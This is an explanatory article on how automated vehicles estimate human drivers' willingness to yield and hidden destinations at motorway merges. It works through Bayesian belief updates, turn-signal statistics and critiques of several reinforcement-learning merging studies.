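The traffic is slow and crowded. Between 10 and 14 cars, each 4 m long, drive at around 5 m/s (18 km/h) along a 150 m lane, and a car that reaches the end reappears at the start. This leaves an average gap of 7 to 11 m, but some gaps are under 2 m.

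### The cooperation level

Each simulated driver has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. The driver compares how long the two cars will take to reach the merge point at their current speeds, and yields if

$$\mathrm{TTM}_{\text{ramp}} < c \times \mathrm{TTM}_{\text{main}},$$

where TTM stands for "time to merge". A driver who yields treats the merging car as if it were already in the main lane directly ahead, and follows it using the IDM. A driver who does not yield follows the real car ahead and ignores the ramp.

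Suppose Driver B is 4 s from the merge point and CAV 1 is 3 s away. Driver B yields only if $c$ is above 0.75. The simulator draws $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so a quarter of drivers would yield. If CAV 1 were 1.5 s away, the threshold would drop to 0.375 and five in eight drivers would yield. A driver with $c=1$ yields to any vehicle that would arrive first, while a driver with $c=0$ never yields.

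The cooperation level describes a driving style, not the probability of yielding, because whether Driver B yields this time also depends on the two arrival times.

### Updating the belief

The filter that estimates $c$ from Driver B's movements considers only $c=1$ and $c=0$, even though the simulated drivers can have any value in between. The symbol $\theta$ denotes the probability that Driver B is cooperative.

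At each step, the filter predicts Driver B's next speed twice, once for each kind of driver, and then compares both predictions with the observed speed. Let $L_1$ be the likelihood of that speed if Driver B is cooperative and $L_0$ the likelihood if not. The case "cooperative, and drives at this speed" has weight $L_1\theta$, and the case "uncooperative, and drives at this speed" has weight $L_0(1-\theta)$. One of the two must be true, so the new belief is the first weight as a share of the total:

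$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_1\,\theta}{L_1\,\theta + L_0\,(1-\theta)}.$$

Bouton and colleagues use a normal distribution for each likelihood, centred on the predicted speed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Suppose CAV 1 starts with a belief of 0.5. The filter predicts 4 m/s if Driver B is yielding and 5 m/s if not, and the observed speed is 4.2 m/s. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(4.2-5)^2-(4.2-4)^2}{2\times 1^2}\right) = e^{0.3} \approx 1.35,$$

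and the new belief is 1.35/2.35, or about 0.57. The speed is four times closer to one prediction than to the other, yet the belief hardly moves, because the two predictions are only one standard deviation apart. (The actual filter also compares positions, but half a second of braking at 2 m/s² shifts a car by only 0.25 m, so this adds little.)

Each further reading with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 1.35. The car in this study makes a decision every 0.5 s, which gives the following timetable.

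| Readings | Belief that Driver B is cooperative | Time | Distance at 5 m/s | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 s | 12.5 m | 62.5 m |
| 8 | 0.92 | 4 s | 20 m | 100 m |
| 10 | 0.95 | 5 s | 25 m | 125 m |

On the 100 m ramp of the opening example, CAV 1 would travel more than 60 m before the estimate reached 0.82, and would run out of ramp before it reached 0.95. A car in a slow queue has more time. In one run that Bouton and colleagues describe, the merging car slows as it approaches, detects a cooperative driver after 13 s and has merged by 18 s.

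Bouton and colleagues chose the standard deviation of 1 m/s rather than measuring it. They added noise because the simulator's sensors are perfect and a driver with a given $c$ always reacts in the same way, so without it a single reading would push the belief to 0 or 1. The standard deviation strongly affects the belief because the exponent depends on its square. At 0.5 m/s, the same single reading would give a belief of 0.77, and five would give more than 0.99. On a real road, the right value would depend on how far real drivers stray from the model's predictions.

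The filter's belief also stays the same while CAV 1 is on course to arrive second, because even a driver with $c=1$ then ignores the ramp and both predictions are the same. A merging car may therefore have to move up just to find out how the other driver responds.

Drivers in the middle of the range cause a different problem. Suppose Driver B has $c=0.5$ and CAV 1 would arrive in three quarters of Driver B's time. Driver B doesn't yield, and after five readings as informative as those above, the belief has fallen to 0.18. CAV 1 then gets further ahead and Driver B starts to brake, but the belief takes five more readings just to return to 0.5.

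### How much the belief helped

Bouton and colleagues tested each version of their car in 1,000 runs of dense traffic. A run counted as a deadlock if the car had not reached a point 50 m past the merge within 50 s. Deadlocks are this setting's form of the freezing robot problem, in which a vehicle stays put because no action looks safe enough.

Three of the agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they differ only in the information they receive about $c$. The planner has no trained policy. Before every decision, it simulates many possible futures from the current situation and picks the action with the best results. Each collision rate is the share of runs with a collision.

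| Agent | Information about $c$ | Collision rate | Deadlocks | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | None, only positions and speeds | 2% | Far fewer than any planner | Close to the fastest planner |
| Learned policy | Belief | About 0.6% | Far fewer than any planner | Similar to the policy given $c$ |
| Learned policy | True value | About 0.6% | Far fewer than any planner | Close to the fastest planner |
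| Planner | True value | 0 | Still a significant number | Slower than the learned policies |
| Planner | Assumes $c=1$ | Well over 1% | More than the learned policies | Fastest |
| Planner | Assumes $c=0$ | Well over 1% | Most | Slowest |

The belief was about as useful as the true value, even though the filter crudely divides drivers into two kinds. Crash rates of 2% and 0.6% correspond to 20 crashes and about six, and a difference that large would occur about one time in a hundred if the two policies were equally safe. However, the study gives one result per method and doesn't describe repeating the training, so part of the gap could be because one training run went better than another.

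The policy without information about $c$ did better than one might expect. Bouton and colleagues suggest that its network may have learned to infer cooperation internally. The network has no memory, so it can't detect that a driver is slowing down, but a large gap in front of a slow car is a sign that its driver has already made room.

A wrong assumption about $c$ hurt the planner's performance, whether it assumed that every driver would yield or that none would. In the first case, the car can crash into a driver who doesn't yield. A crash can also happen in the second case, because the car may plan to merge just behind Driver A, who then brakes to let it in.

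The reward helps to explain why the learned policies still crash. Finishing earns 1, a crash earns −1, and each half-second of delay multiplies either value by 0.95. Finishing after 10 s is therefore worth 0.36, and finishing after 20 s only 0.13. If the car can either wait and finish safely at 20 s, or push in now and either finish at 10 s or crash at 5 s, pushing in gives the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 24%. Few passengers would accept a risk close to that to save ten seconds. If the car always crashes when the driver fails to yield, this reward favors pushing in once the car's belief that the driver will yield reaches 0.76, which takes just four readings like the one above.

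The table does not include a planner with a belief. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested one on a different task, in which a car must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within 1 km. Their simulator does not allow crashes, so they counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed to below 15 m/s. Compared with planners that did not estimate driving style, the planner with a full belief typically had half as many unsafe runs or reached the target lane 50% more often. Another version tracked the same kind of belief but planned as if its average were the truth. It usually beat the planners without estimates, but it was overconfident and reached the lane often at the expense of safety.

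### Learning the estimate from labelled drivers

A neural network can replace the hand-written filter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to infer each driver's latent state, either conservative or aggressive, at a T-junction where a car has to turn right into dense traffic. When the car approaches, conservative drivers reduce their gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive drivers reduce theirs to between 0.4 and 0.7. The ranges overlap from 0.5 to 0.7, so a single gap is often consistent with both types.

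Ma and colleagues gave the driving policy the true driver types during training and a second network's estimates of them during testing. Keeping the two networks separate worked much better than letting them share layers, but even the best version completed the turn in only about 30% of runs. In most of the failed runs, the car was still waiting at the junction because the traffic was too dense to enter without a collision.

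Tabrizian, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Latent State Inference for Autonomous On-ramp Merging*, brought this approach to the ramp with an agent called L3IS. It has four parts:

- a classifier that labels each surrounding driver as aggressive or cooperative
- a policy that chooses the acceleration
- a second policy that decides whether to change lane
- a safety controller that predicts positions one step ahead and overrides either policy if a gap would become too small.

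To train the classifier, Tabrizian and colleagues let a car drive at random through 1,000 simulated merges and recorded every driver's position, speed and true style. The classifier was 96.34% accurate on test data. If its errors were independent, it would label all five neighbours in a group of five correctly 83% of the time.

That accuracy may depend more on the simulator's settings than on how real drivers behave. Tabrizian and colleagues gave aggressive drivers maximum speeds of 10 to 13 m/s and cooperative ones 8 to 11 m/s. The classifier receives each car's speed, and a car doing 12 m/s can only be aggressive. "Cooperative" in this study also differs from a high $c$. These drivers are slower and mostly keep a longer time gap, which leaves more room to merge, but the label does not indicate whether they would brake for a car on the ramp.

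The merge is simulated in SUMO, on a five-lane road with traffic volumes from recordings of US Highway 101. Half of the surrounding drivers are aggressive. L3IS succeeded in 99.90% of 1,000 test runs and had no collisions. It failed only when it did not merge in time. A baseline with the same two policies but no classifier or safety controller succeeded in 90.88%. The nine-point difference combines the effects of both additions, so it can't be credited to the classifier alone.

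### Deciding on old information

L3IS receives other cars' positions and speeds by radio, so human-driven cars in mixed traffic would need transmitters too. To handle late messages, Tabrizian and colleagues built a second version, AL3IS, which assumes a constant delay. Its policies receive the latest available traffic data and every action the car has taken since. If the data is one second old, the car can use those actions to calculate how far it has moved, but it still has to estimate what the other cars did. A car at 12 m/s travels 12 m in that second.

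| Delay | Success rate, AL3IS | Success rate, L3IS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 93.84 ± 4.43% | 78.94 ± 4.64% |
| 2 s | 86.36 ± 1.86% | 82.17 ± 9.21% |
| 3 s | 81.26 ± 2.79% | 79.19 ± 0.71% |
| 10 s | 61.93 ± 8.30% | 64.39 ± 1.93% |
| 15 s | 59.56 ± 3.99% | 56.97 ± 4.00% |

Remembering its own actions clearly helped the car at a delay of one second. From two seconds on, the two versions perform similarly, and at ten seconds L3IS is slightly ahead, but by much less than the spread of the results. Tabrizian and colleagues attribute the rise in collisions at longer delays to the safety controller, which checks gaps using outdated observations and cannot correct for the delay.

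The longest delays give a useful baseline. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers the 80 m merge lane in under seven seconds, so with a ten-second delay it would reach the end before receiving any data recorded after it entered. Both versions still succeeded in roughly 60% of runs, so a good part of this task seems possible with almost no useful information about the other cars.

Delays this long are unrealistic. Tabrizian and colleagues cite a worst-case average delay of 0.3 s, when half of all messages fail to arrive. They did not test that delay, but the result at one second suggests that AL3IS would lose at most about six percentage points.

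### When drivers do not fit the model

A filter's driver model limits how accurate its estimates can be. Bouton and colleagues predict drivers' behavior with the same rule that controls the drivers in the simulator, as does Chen and colleagues' safety supervisor. If Driver B slows down because of a phone call, the filter counts this as cooperation.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested what happens when the model is wrong by leaving their planners' assumptions unchanged and varying how much the simulated drivers differed from one another. At the widest setting, for example, drivers wanted time gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 s, while the planners still assumed 1 to 2 s. Performance fell considerably when drivers varied more than the planners assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend starting with a wide range of possible drivers. All of the simulated drivers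 still followed the IDM and MOBIL, which the researchers name as the study's main weakness.

Real people differ from these models in more than their parameter values. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive towards a merge point. Each person controlled one car with pedals and could not see the other person. Neither had right of way, and they would collide if both kept their speed. Each pair went through each of 11 starting situations ten times.

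The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the ten situations where the cars did not start on equal terms, the same side went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. Personal differences were small. In Siebinga and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest bias towards one driver in any pair had about the same effect as 1 m of headway at the merge point.

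This suggests that CAV 1 should base its initial belief on the situation instead of always starting at 0.5. If the positions and speeds alone justify a belief of 0.9, CAV 1 arrives with more evidence than seven of the readings in the example would provide. The experiment used a simplified view from above, and the only penalty for a crash was a 20-second wait. Personality may therefore matter more on a real motorway, where drivers on the through lane also have priority.

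Siebinga and colleagues also found that people choose an acceleration and hold it for a while before deciding again, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. The Bayesian update treats five readings as five separate pieces of evidence, but all five may result from one decision, in which case a belief of 0.82 is too confident.

Some drivers make room by changing lanes instead of slowing down. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) examined 4,113 drivers directly behind a merging car on American and German motorways and found that 3.3% moved to another lane (2.3% at the American sites and 7.8% at the German ones). The cooperation model does not include this reaction, so a driver who keeps a steady 5 m/s while preparing to change lanes would look uncooperative.

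People also change their minds, while $c$ is fixed for the whole run. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) includes a ramp merge against a driver who switches speed along the way. A filter can allow for this by assuming a small chance of a switch at every step. With a 10% chance, the five readings in the example would raise the belief to 0.73 instead of 0.82. Three equally strong readings in the other direction would then bring it below 0.5, whereas the original filter would take five to return to 0.5.

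The learned classifier answers only part of this objection. It doesn't need a formula for how each kind of driver behaves, and it can pick up patterns that nobody specified. But its training examples and labels both come from SUMO drivers that follow the IDM. Tabrizian and colleagues criticise the earlier T-junction work for giving the driving policy the true driver types during training, which is impractical on a real road. Their own policies don't receive this information, but training their classifier still requires it. They leave unfamiliar driving styles to future work. Ma and colleagues changed the mix of drivers and the spread of their gaps after training. Their method held up better than the alternatives, but the drivers were still of the same two types.

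Another option is to skip the estimate and train against a wider variety of drivers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) first trained a merging policy against hand-written drivers. They then trained lane-keeping drivers against a mix that included that policy, and kept alternating between the two up to level five. The merging policies from levels three and five coped better with unfamiliar drivers than the one from level one. All three succeeded in more than 90% of runs but collided in more than 2%.

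Work from 2025 still uses explicit estimates. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* uses Bayes' rule to estimate the speed each driver wants to reach. This improved the planner's results in simulated scenarios, including a merge, with 500 runs of each. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* estimates driving style during the merge and uses it in a game where the self-driving car yields or merges and the human yields or accelerates.

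A model that predicts movements directly needs no labels, because any recording of traffic shows what each car did next. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) use one such model, SMART, in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. Their planner generates many possible manoeuvres for its own car. For a representative selection of them, SMART simulates several possible responses by the surrounding traffic, step by step. If Driver B brakes in most of the simulations where CAV 1 moves over now, the estimated risk of that manoeuvre is low.

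The planner had no collisions in 20 simulated on-ramp merges and took 8.3 s on average. Mustafa and colleagues compared it with four simpler planners that use the same prediction model. One of them ignores its own plans when predicting the other cars. It took 11.5 s and crashed in two of the 20 runs. The other three crashed in three to five runs because they overestimated how likely drivers were to yield. With only 20 runs, zero crashes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, and the difference from two crashes could easily be luck.

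This is still a better test of a wrong driver model than the earlier ones, because the simulated drivers do not follow the model used to predict them. They follow the Merge Reactive IDM, a version of the IDM that includes yielding. According to Holley and colleagues, its developers tuned it on a large set of real merges. It controls only a driver's speed, so these drivers can't move over for a merging car either.

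## Human drivers whose destinations are hidden

Whether a gap opens for CAV 1 can depend on where Driver A is going. Suppose the ramp lane in the opening example continues to an exit, so drivers leaving the motorway have to move into it, and the next car is 45 m ahead of Driver A. If Driver A leaves, the 45 m space in front of Driver B grows to 95 m (two gaps plus the length of Driver A's car), and CAV 1 has room whether or not Driver B yields. If Driver A stays, CAV 1 probably needs Driver B to yield.

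A driver's destination is harder to infer than their willingness to yield, because CAV 1 can't do anything to reveal it. Edging towards the line may show how Driver B responds to a merging car, but not which exit Driver A wants. Until Driver A starts preparing to exit, they drive the same way whether they are leaving or going straight on, so further observations would not change CAV 1's belief. However, most drivers keep the same destination for the whole trip, so evidence about it doesn't go out of date within seconds.

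Drivers can start preparing to exit very late. In *From “warning” to “guidance”* (2026), a closure ahead forced drivers to leave an eight-lane freeway. When the sign only warned of the closure, they began to change lanes an average of 1,192 m into the sign's zone of influence in clear weather, with a standard deviation of 615 m, or about 25 s of driving at 25 m/s. Some moved over at once, and others waited until traffic devices further on forced them to. Adding an instruction to keep right to exit reduced the average to 226 m and the standard deviation to 58 m. The result suggests that a driver who is still in the through lane may well be leaving, although an ordinary exit differs from a closure.

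### Two cars that have to swap lanes

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun et al., 2018) studies a small version of this problem called the double merge. A human-driven car and a self-driving car start side by side, and each must move into the other's lane before the road ends. They can collide if both steer across at once, so one has to get ahead first.

The self-driving car plans for both vehicles. At each step, a car's reward is −10 for a collision, 0 outside its target lane and between about 0.8 and 1 inside it, with the maximum in the centre. The planner combines the self-driving car's total reward $R_R$ with the human's total reward $R_H$:

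$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H .$$

The planner searches for the pair of action sequences, one per car, that gives the highest $R_J$. The self-driving car carries out the first action of its sequence, treats the other sequence as a prediction of what the human will do, and plans again 0.2 s later. With five actions per car there are 25 joint actions, so a six-second plan in steps of 0.2 s would have $25^{30}$ possibilities. Bansal and colleagues reduced this to $25^6$, or about 244 million, by making the planner hold each action for one second. The search then usually finished within 0.2 s.

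The selfishness factor $\alpha$ affects both how considerately the self-driving car drives and how its planner predicts human actions. At $\alpha=1$, the planner predicts that the human will take whichever actions suit the self-driving car best.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by having 21 people drive the human car with a keyboard while looking at the road from above. They kept only the data from the 19 who had a driving licence. The road was 100 or 200 m long, and the human car started at 15 m/s, which covers 100 m in 6.7 s. The self-driving car showed its target lane with its indicator. The table gives the share of trials in which each car failed to reach its target lane.

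| Selfishness factor $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Self-driving car | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

The completely unselfish car, the only one of the six that planned purely for the human's benefit, did worst. Its own lane had no effect on its reward, so once the human was out of the way it steered more or less at random. Participants also rated it the least considerate. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational.

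More surprisingly, the self-driving car failed less often at 0.6 than at 1, where it gave no weight to the other drivers. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the car's predictions, since real drivers pursue their own goals and a planner that assumes otherwise has to keep changing its plan. That is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with one failure in 47 trials at 0.6 and four in 60 at 1, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence on merging times is somewhat better. The humans reached their lane significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1, although the test treated repeated trials by the same person as independent.

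The simulation gave the planner the human's target lane without error, so the planner only had to work out which car would go first. In one trial the human braked and the self-driving car sped up to go first, while in another the human sped up and the self-driving car moved in behind. A human who wanted to stay in their lane would have been a much harder test. The planner assigns the human a positive reward only in the other lane, so it would have kept predicting a lane change.

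### What a turn signal is worth

On a real road, the most direct evidence of a destination is a turn signal. Suppose that 30% of drivers take the exit and 70% of those signal, while 2% of the other drivers signal by mistake. For 1,000 drivers, these invented numbers give:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the exit | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Stay on the motorway | 14 | 686 | 700 |
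| Share who take the exit | 94% | 12% | 30% |

If Driver A signals, the probability of an exit rises from 30% to 94%. If Driver A doesn't signal, it falls only to 12%, because 90 of the 776 drivers who don't signal still exit. Suppose CAV 1 can merge if Driver A exits or Driver B yields, and Driver B yields half the time regardless of what Driver A does. CAV 1's chance of a usable gap is then 97% with a signal and 56% without one, when it relies almost entirely on Driver B yielding.

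Real drivers signal less reliably than in this example, at least before they start to change lanes. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, analysed 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg. The drivers signalled before starting the lane change in 60% of cases, only after starting in 33%, and never in 7%. Lin and Bao, in *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, examined 31,211 overtaking manoeuvres in data from instrumented cars in Michigan. Those drivers signalled before starting in 36% of cases, only after starting in 35%, and never in 29%.

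A signal that comes on when the car is already crossing over barely helps predict the move. Counting only the earlier signals and keeping the other two invented numbers changes the example as follows.

| Exiting drivers who signal in advance | Probability of exit after a signal | Probability of exit without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (invented) | 94% | 12% |
| 60% (Gothenburg) | 93% | 15% |
| 36% (Michigan) | 89% | 22% |

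With the Michigan rate, more than a fifth of the drivers who show no signal are about to leave.

Signals also give little advance warning. Drivers in Michigan who signalled before moving right did so 2.2 s ahead on average, or 55 m at 25 m/s. Ten seconds before the exit, hardly any of the drivers who will signal have done so. The absence of a signal is then almost no evidence, and CAV 1 should still put the probability close to 30%.

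These rates come from lane changes in general (in Michigan, from overtaking), and drivers may signal more often before exits because they plan them. Jokhio and colleagues cite an American study of crashes and near-crashes in which drivers signalled 85% of planned lane changes to the left but only 24% of those made to avoid hitting something ahead. The Gothenburg rate may also be atypical, because 11 professional test drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes. In the earlier studies that Jokhio and colleagues summarise, signal use ranges from about 40% to 92%, and the highest figure comes from drivers who had an observer in the car.

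Neither dataset can be used to check the figure of 2% for drivers who signal by mistake, because both start from lane changes that took place and so leave out drivers who signalled but stayed in their lane. If the figure were 10%, the probability of an exit after CAV 1 sees a signal would be 75% instead of 94%. Some drivers who signal without exiting aren't making a mistake, since a driver may signal right just to move into a slower lane.

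Predicting the lane change avoids this ambiguity. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes a recursive Bayesian filter that estimates at each moment whether a driver will stay in the lane, move left or move right. For this merge, CAV 1 only needs to predict whether Driver A is about to leave the lane, not why. But it could start adjusting its speed much earlier if it had Driver A's destination.

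### iPLAN: driving style and the next few movements

Multi-agent policies can learn to estimate hidden properties of other drivers while learning to drive. In *iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023), each self-driving vehicle does this from its own observations. The vehicles exchange no messages and share no network weights, and no central critic combines their information during training.

Each vehicle makes two estimates for every neighbour, and both take the form of a list of numbers that a network learns to produce:

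- The *behavioural incentive* represents driving style. A recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, computes it from the neighbour's recent positions and speeds. The system then blends the result with its previous estimate, so that one odd movement doesn't change it much.
- The *instant incentive* represents how the neighbour is reacting to the traffic around it right now. One network weighs how strongly the nearby vehicles affect one another, and a recurrent network follows how this changes over time.

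The vehicle's policy receives both estimates along with the current observation and chooses among the same five actions as in Chen and colleagues' system.

Wu and colleagues trained the estimates by adding networks that use them to predict the neighbours' next movements. They then used the prediction errors to improve the estimates. Unlike Tabrizian and colleagues' classifier, this method needs no labels. But the numbers in the estimates have no defined meaning, so nobody can read them as the probability that Driver B will yield or that Driver A will exit.

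The method is also unlikely to infer a destination early, because its predictions cover a fixed number of steps. If Driver A's exit is further away than that, information about it would not improve the predictions, so training would not favour estimates that include it.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated multi-lane highway based on highway-env, with five learning vehicles among rule-based drivers. In "mild" traffic, 80% of the rule-based drivers were normal, 10% aggressive and 10% conservative. In "chaotic" traffic, 40% were normal, 30% aggressive and 30% conservative. The success rate below is the share of learning vehicles that had not collided after 90 steps, over 64 runs. QMIX and MAPPO train with information from all agents, while IPPO trains each vehicle separately.

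| Method | Success, mild | Success, chaotic | Average speed, chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 67.5% | 19.7% | 27.1 m/s |
| MAPPO | 32.8% | 16.3% | 29.5 m/s |
| IPPO | 49.1% | 42.5% | 22.3 m/s |
| iPLAN, behavioural incentive only | 45.6% | 35.3% | 21.7 m/s |
| iPLAN, instant incentive only | 68.4% | 61.9% | 20.9 m/s |
| iPLAN, both | 68.4% | 67.8% | 21.6 m/s |

Most of the benefit came from predicting immediate reactions. Adding an estimate of driving style raised the success rate in chaotic traffic from 61.9% to 67.8%, but both figures have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the style estimate on its own did no better than IPPO. These results are too weak to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that vehicles clearly need the style estimate in chaotic traffic.

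Part of iPLAN's advantage over QMIX and MAPPO in chaotic traffic also comes from differences in speed. The reward favours speeds up to 30 m/s, and the MAPPO vehicles drove at almost exactly that speed and crashed. Even with both estimates, nearly a third of the iPLAN vehicles collided within the 90 steps.

This highway has no ramps or exits, so no driver has to be in a particular lane by a particular point. Wu and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to a hidden destination. Three simple simulated agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and nobody assigns them landmarks. Each agent is drawn to the nearest landmark, two may head for the same one, and each has to infer the others' destinations from their movements. iPLAN earned the highest reward in this test too. But the agents can switch targets at any step, unlike a driver who has to take a particular exit.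 A harder version adds a fourth agent that moves at random and has no destination to infer.

### Trust-MARL: whether the last move helped

*Trust-MARL*, from June 2025, is a system for on-ramp merging in which each CAV keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour, including human drivers. The score starts at 0.5. After each interaction, the CAV updates the old score $T$ with

$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,\delta,$$

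where $\delta$ is 1 if the neighbour's action helped the CAV to reach its goal and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose Driver B speeds up and closes the gap. CAV 1's trust in Driver B falls from 0.5 to 0.2, then rises to 0.68 if Driver B eases off. The threshold for cooperating is 0.4. With these settings, only the latest action determines whether trust is above the threshold, because a helpful action always raises it to at least 0.6 and an unhelpful one always lowers it below 0.4, whatever the driver did before. This differs from the paper's description of trust as something built up over past interactions.

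The history does affect how much of the CAV's reward comes from its neighbours' rewards instead of its own. A cooperation factor sets this share, rising from 0 at a trust of 0.4 to 1 at full trust. The factor is 0.47 at a trust of 0.68 and 0.67 at a trust of 0.8.

The policy is an actor-critic network with a memory of recent observations, trained with MASAC, a method that rewards varied behaviour. A separate module uses game theory for lane changes. Two CAVs can agree on a joint plan if one invites the other and it accepts. A human driver can't answer an invitation, so the CAV assigns probabilities to the driver accelerating, holding speed, slowing down or changing lane, and picks its best response.

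CAV 1 scores drivers without estimating where they are going, so a driver's destination could easily distort the score. If Driver A moves right to take the exit, the space ahead of Driver B grows and CAV 1 counts the move as cooperative. A driver who cuts across in front of CAV 1 to reach the same exit loses trust. Both drivers are only following their routes, and their moves don't show how they would treat a merging car.

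The tests could not reveal this problem because the simulated road, a 10 km, two-lane highway with an on-ramp, has no exit. The simulated human drivers follow the IDM and MOBIL models. In the densest traffic, 900 vehicles per hour, the reported collision rate for merges was 10.5% with human drivers alone. When every vehicle was a CAV, the rate was 5.2% with fixed rules, about 4% with multi-agent learning but no cooperation, about 3.2% with trust and game theory but no learning, and 2.5% with the full system.

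The 2.5% rate therefore comes from traffic with no human drivers. For mixed traffic, the paper reports a rate below 3% once CAVs made up more than 70% of vehicles. The best evidence that its method copes with human drivers comes from a test in which the share of CAVs suddenly dropped from 70% to 30%. Traffic flow took 410 s to return to 90% of its earlier level with this method, 610 s with the trust method without learning, and 820 s with learning without cooperation.

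The absolute collision rates are hard to believe. With 900 vehicles per hour, 80% of them on the two main lanes, each main lane carries one car every ten seconds, or roughly every 300 m. A crash in one of every ten merges would be strange in traffic this thin, especially with a car-following model designed to avoid collisions. The text also calls these events conflicts, so the rates may include near misses.

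It is also unclear how much the trust score contributes. The ablation table lists a 1.2% reduction in collisions for *Trust-MARL*, the smallest reduction among the four versions tested, which would mean that adding trust made the system worse. The text, however, treats 1.2% as the collision rate that remained.

### Which tests hide a destination

In a plain on-ramp test, every driver's destination is obvious because vehicles on the ramp have to merge and vehicles on the through lane continue. In Bouton and colleagues' test, the main lane is a loop, so nobody can leave it. Destinations are also obvious in Liu and colleagues' bottleneck test, where every driver in the lane that ends has to leave it. The hidden information in these tests is when a driver will move and whether the driver will yield.

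Destinations matter much more in a weaving section, where an off-ramp closely follows an on-ramp and the vehicles entering and leaving must cross paths. *Bi-Level Control of Weaving Sections in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2024) simulates a 535 m section based on one near Basel, with two main lanes and one auxiliary lane. A roadside controller divides the section into 60 cells and receives the number of vehicles in each cell, their average speed and the share not yet in their destination lane. It then sets how the CAVs in that cell balance speed, reaching their exit and limiting disturbance to other traffic, and each CAV plans its own path with MPC.

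This works only if the controller has every human driver's destination. The study assumes that human-driven vehicles also have transmitters, and it includes each vehicle's destination lane in the data. A transmitter can send position and speed automatically, but it can send a destination only if the driver has entered one in a connected navigation system, which many people don't do on a road they drive every day.

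With 20% CAVs, the full system raised the average speed from 55.5 to 60.4 km/h. With MPC in the CAVs but no roadside controller, the average speed was 58.0 km/h, so about half of the gain did not depend on collecting everyone's destination.

The CAVs also predict the paths of nearby human drivers, partly from each driver's lane-change intention. Under the study's proposal, they would read this intention from the turn signal. The training data came from simulation and included each driver's lane-change commands. In effect, every simulated driver has a turn signal that is always right, whereas in Gothenburg only 60% of lane changes began with a signal. Over 16 steps (3.2 s), the prediction error grew almost ninefold along the road but only by a quarter across it, as one would expect if the network's input already shows which drivers are about to change lane.

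More recent work on weaving assumes that the share of vehicles heading to each destination is known. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) describes the moves of entering and exiting vehicles as "predetermined by their initial intentions" and lets only the through drivers in the lane next to the ramps choose whether to stay there or move over to avoid the merging traffic. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate this choice for individual vehicles in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*. Human drivers gradually shift towards the lane where they face less delay. CAVs do the same but also count the delay they cause to others, with a weight that the fleet operator sets.

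The vehicles in this model need the fractions of traffic that are entering, exiting and going through, but not which vehicle belongs to which group. These fractions are enough to choose a lane when the aim is to reduce average delay. Paul and colleagues study imperfect information only about the state of traffic. Sharing estimates between vehicles helped while demand was steady but could make them slow to adapt when it changed abruptly. For CAV 1, a reliable figure of 30% for exiting traffic would provide a starting belief about whether Driver A will exit, but any further evidence would have to come from watching Driver A's car.

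*Meta-MSCC* (2025) instead aims to train a single model that can adapt to many weaving segments. The table shows how the other tests handle the human drivers' destinations.

| Test | Human drivers' destinations | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| On-ramp merge, *Trust-MARL* | The same for everyone in a given lane | Timing and yielding |
| Double merge, Bansal and colleagues | The planner receives the target lane | Who goes first |
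| Highway, Wu and colleagues | None | Driving style and next movements |
| Weaving section, *Bi-Level Control of Weaving Sections in Mixed Traffic Environments* | The roadside controller receives every destination lane | How each driver follows and changes lanes |
| Weaving section, Paul and colleagues | The vehicles receive the overall proportions | The state of traffic |

None of these tests requires a CAV to work out which lane or exit a particular human driver wants, so good results in them are no evidence that a system could handle Driver A.

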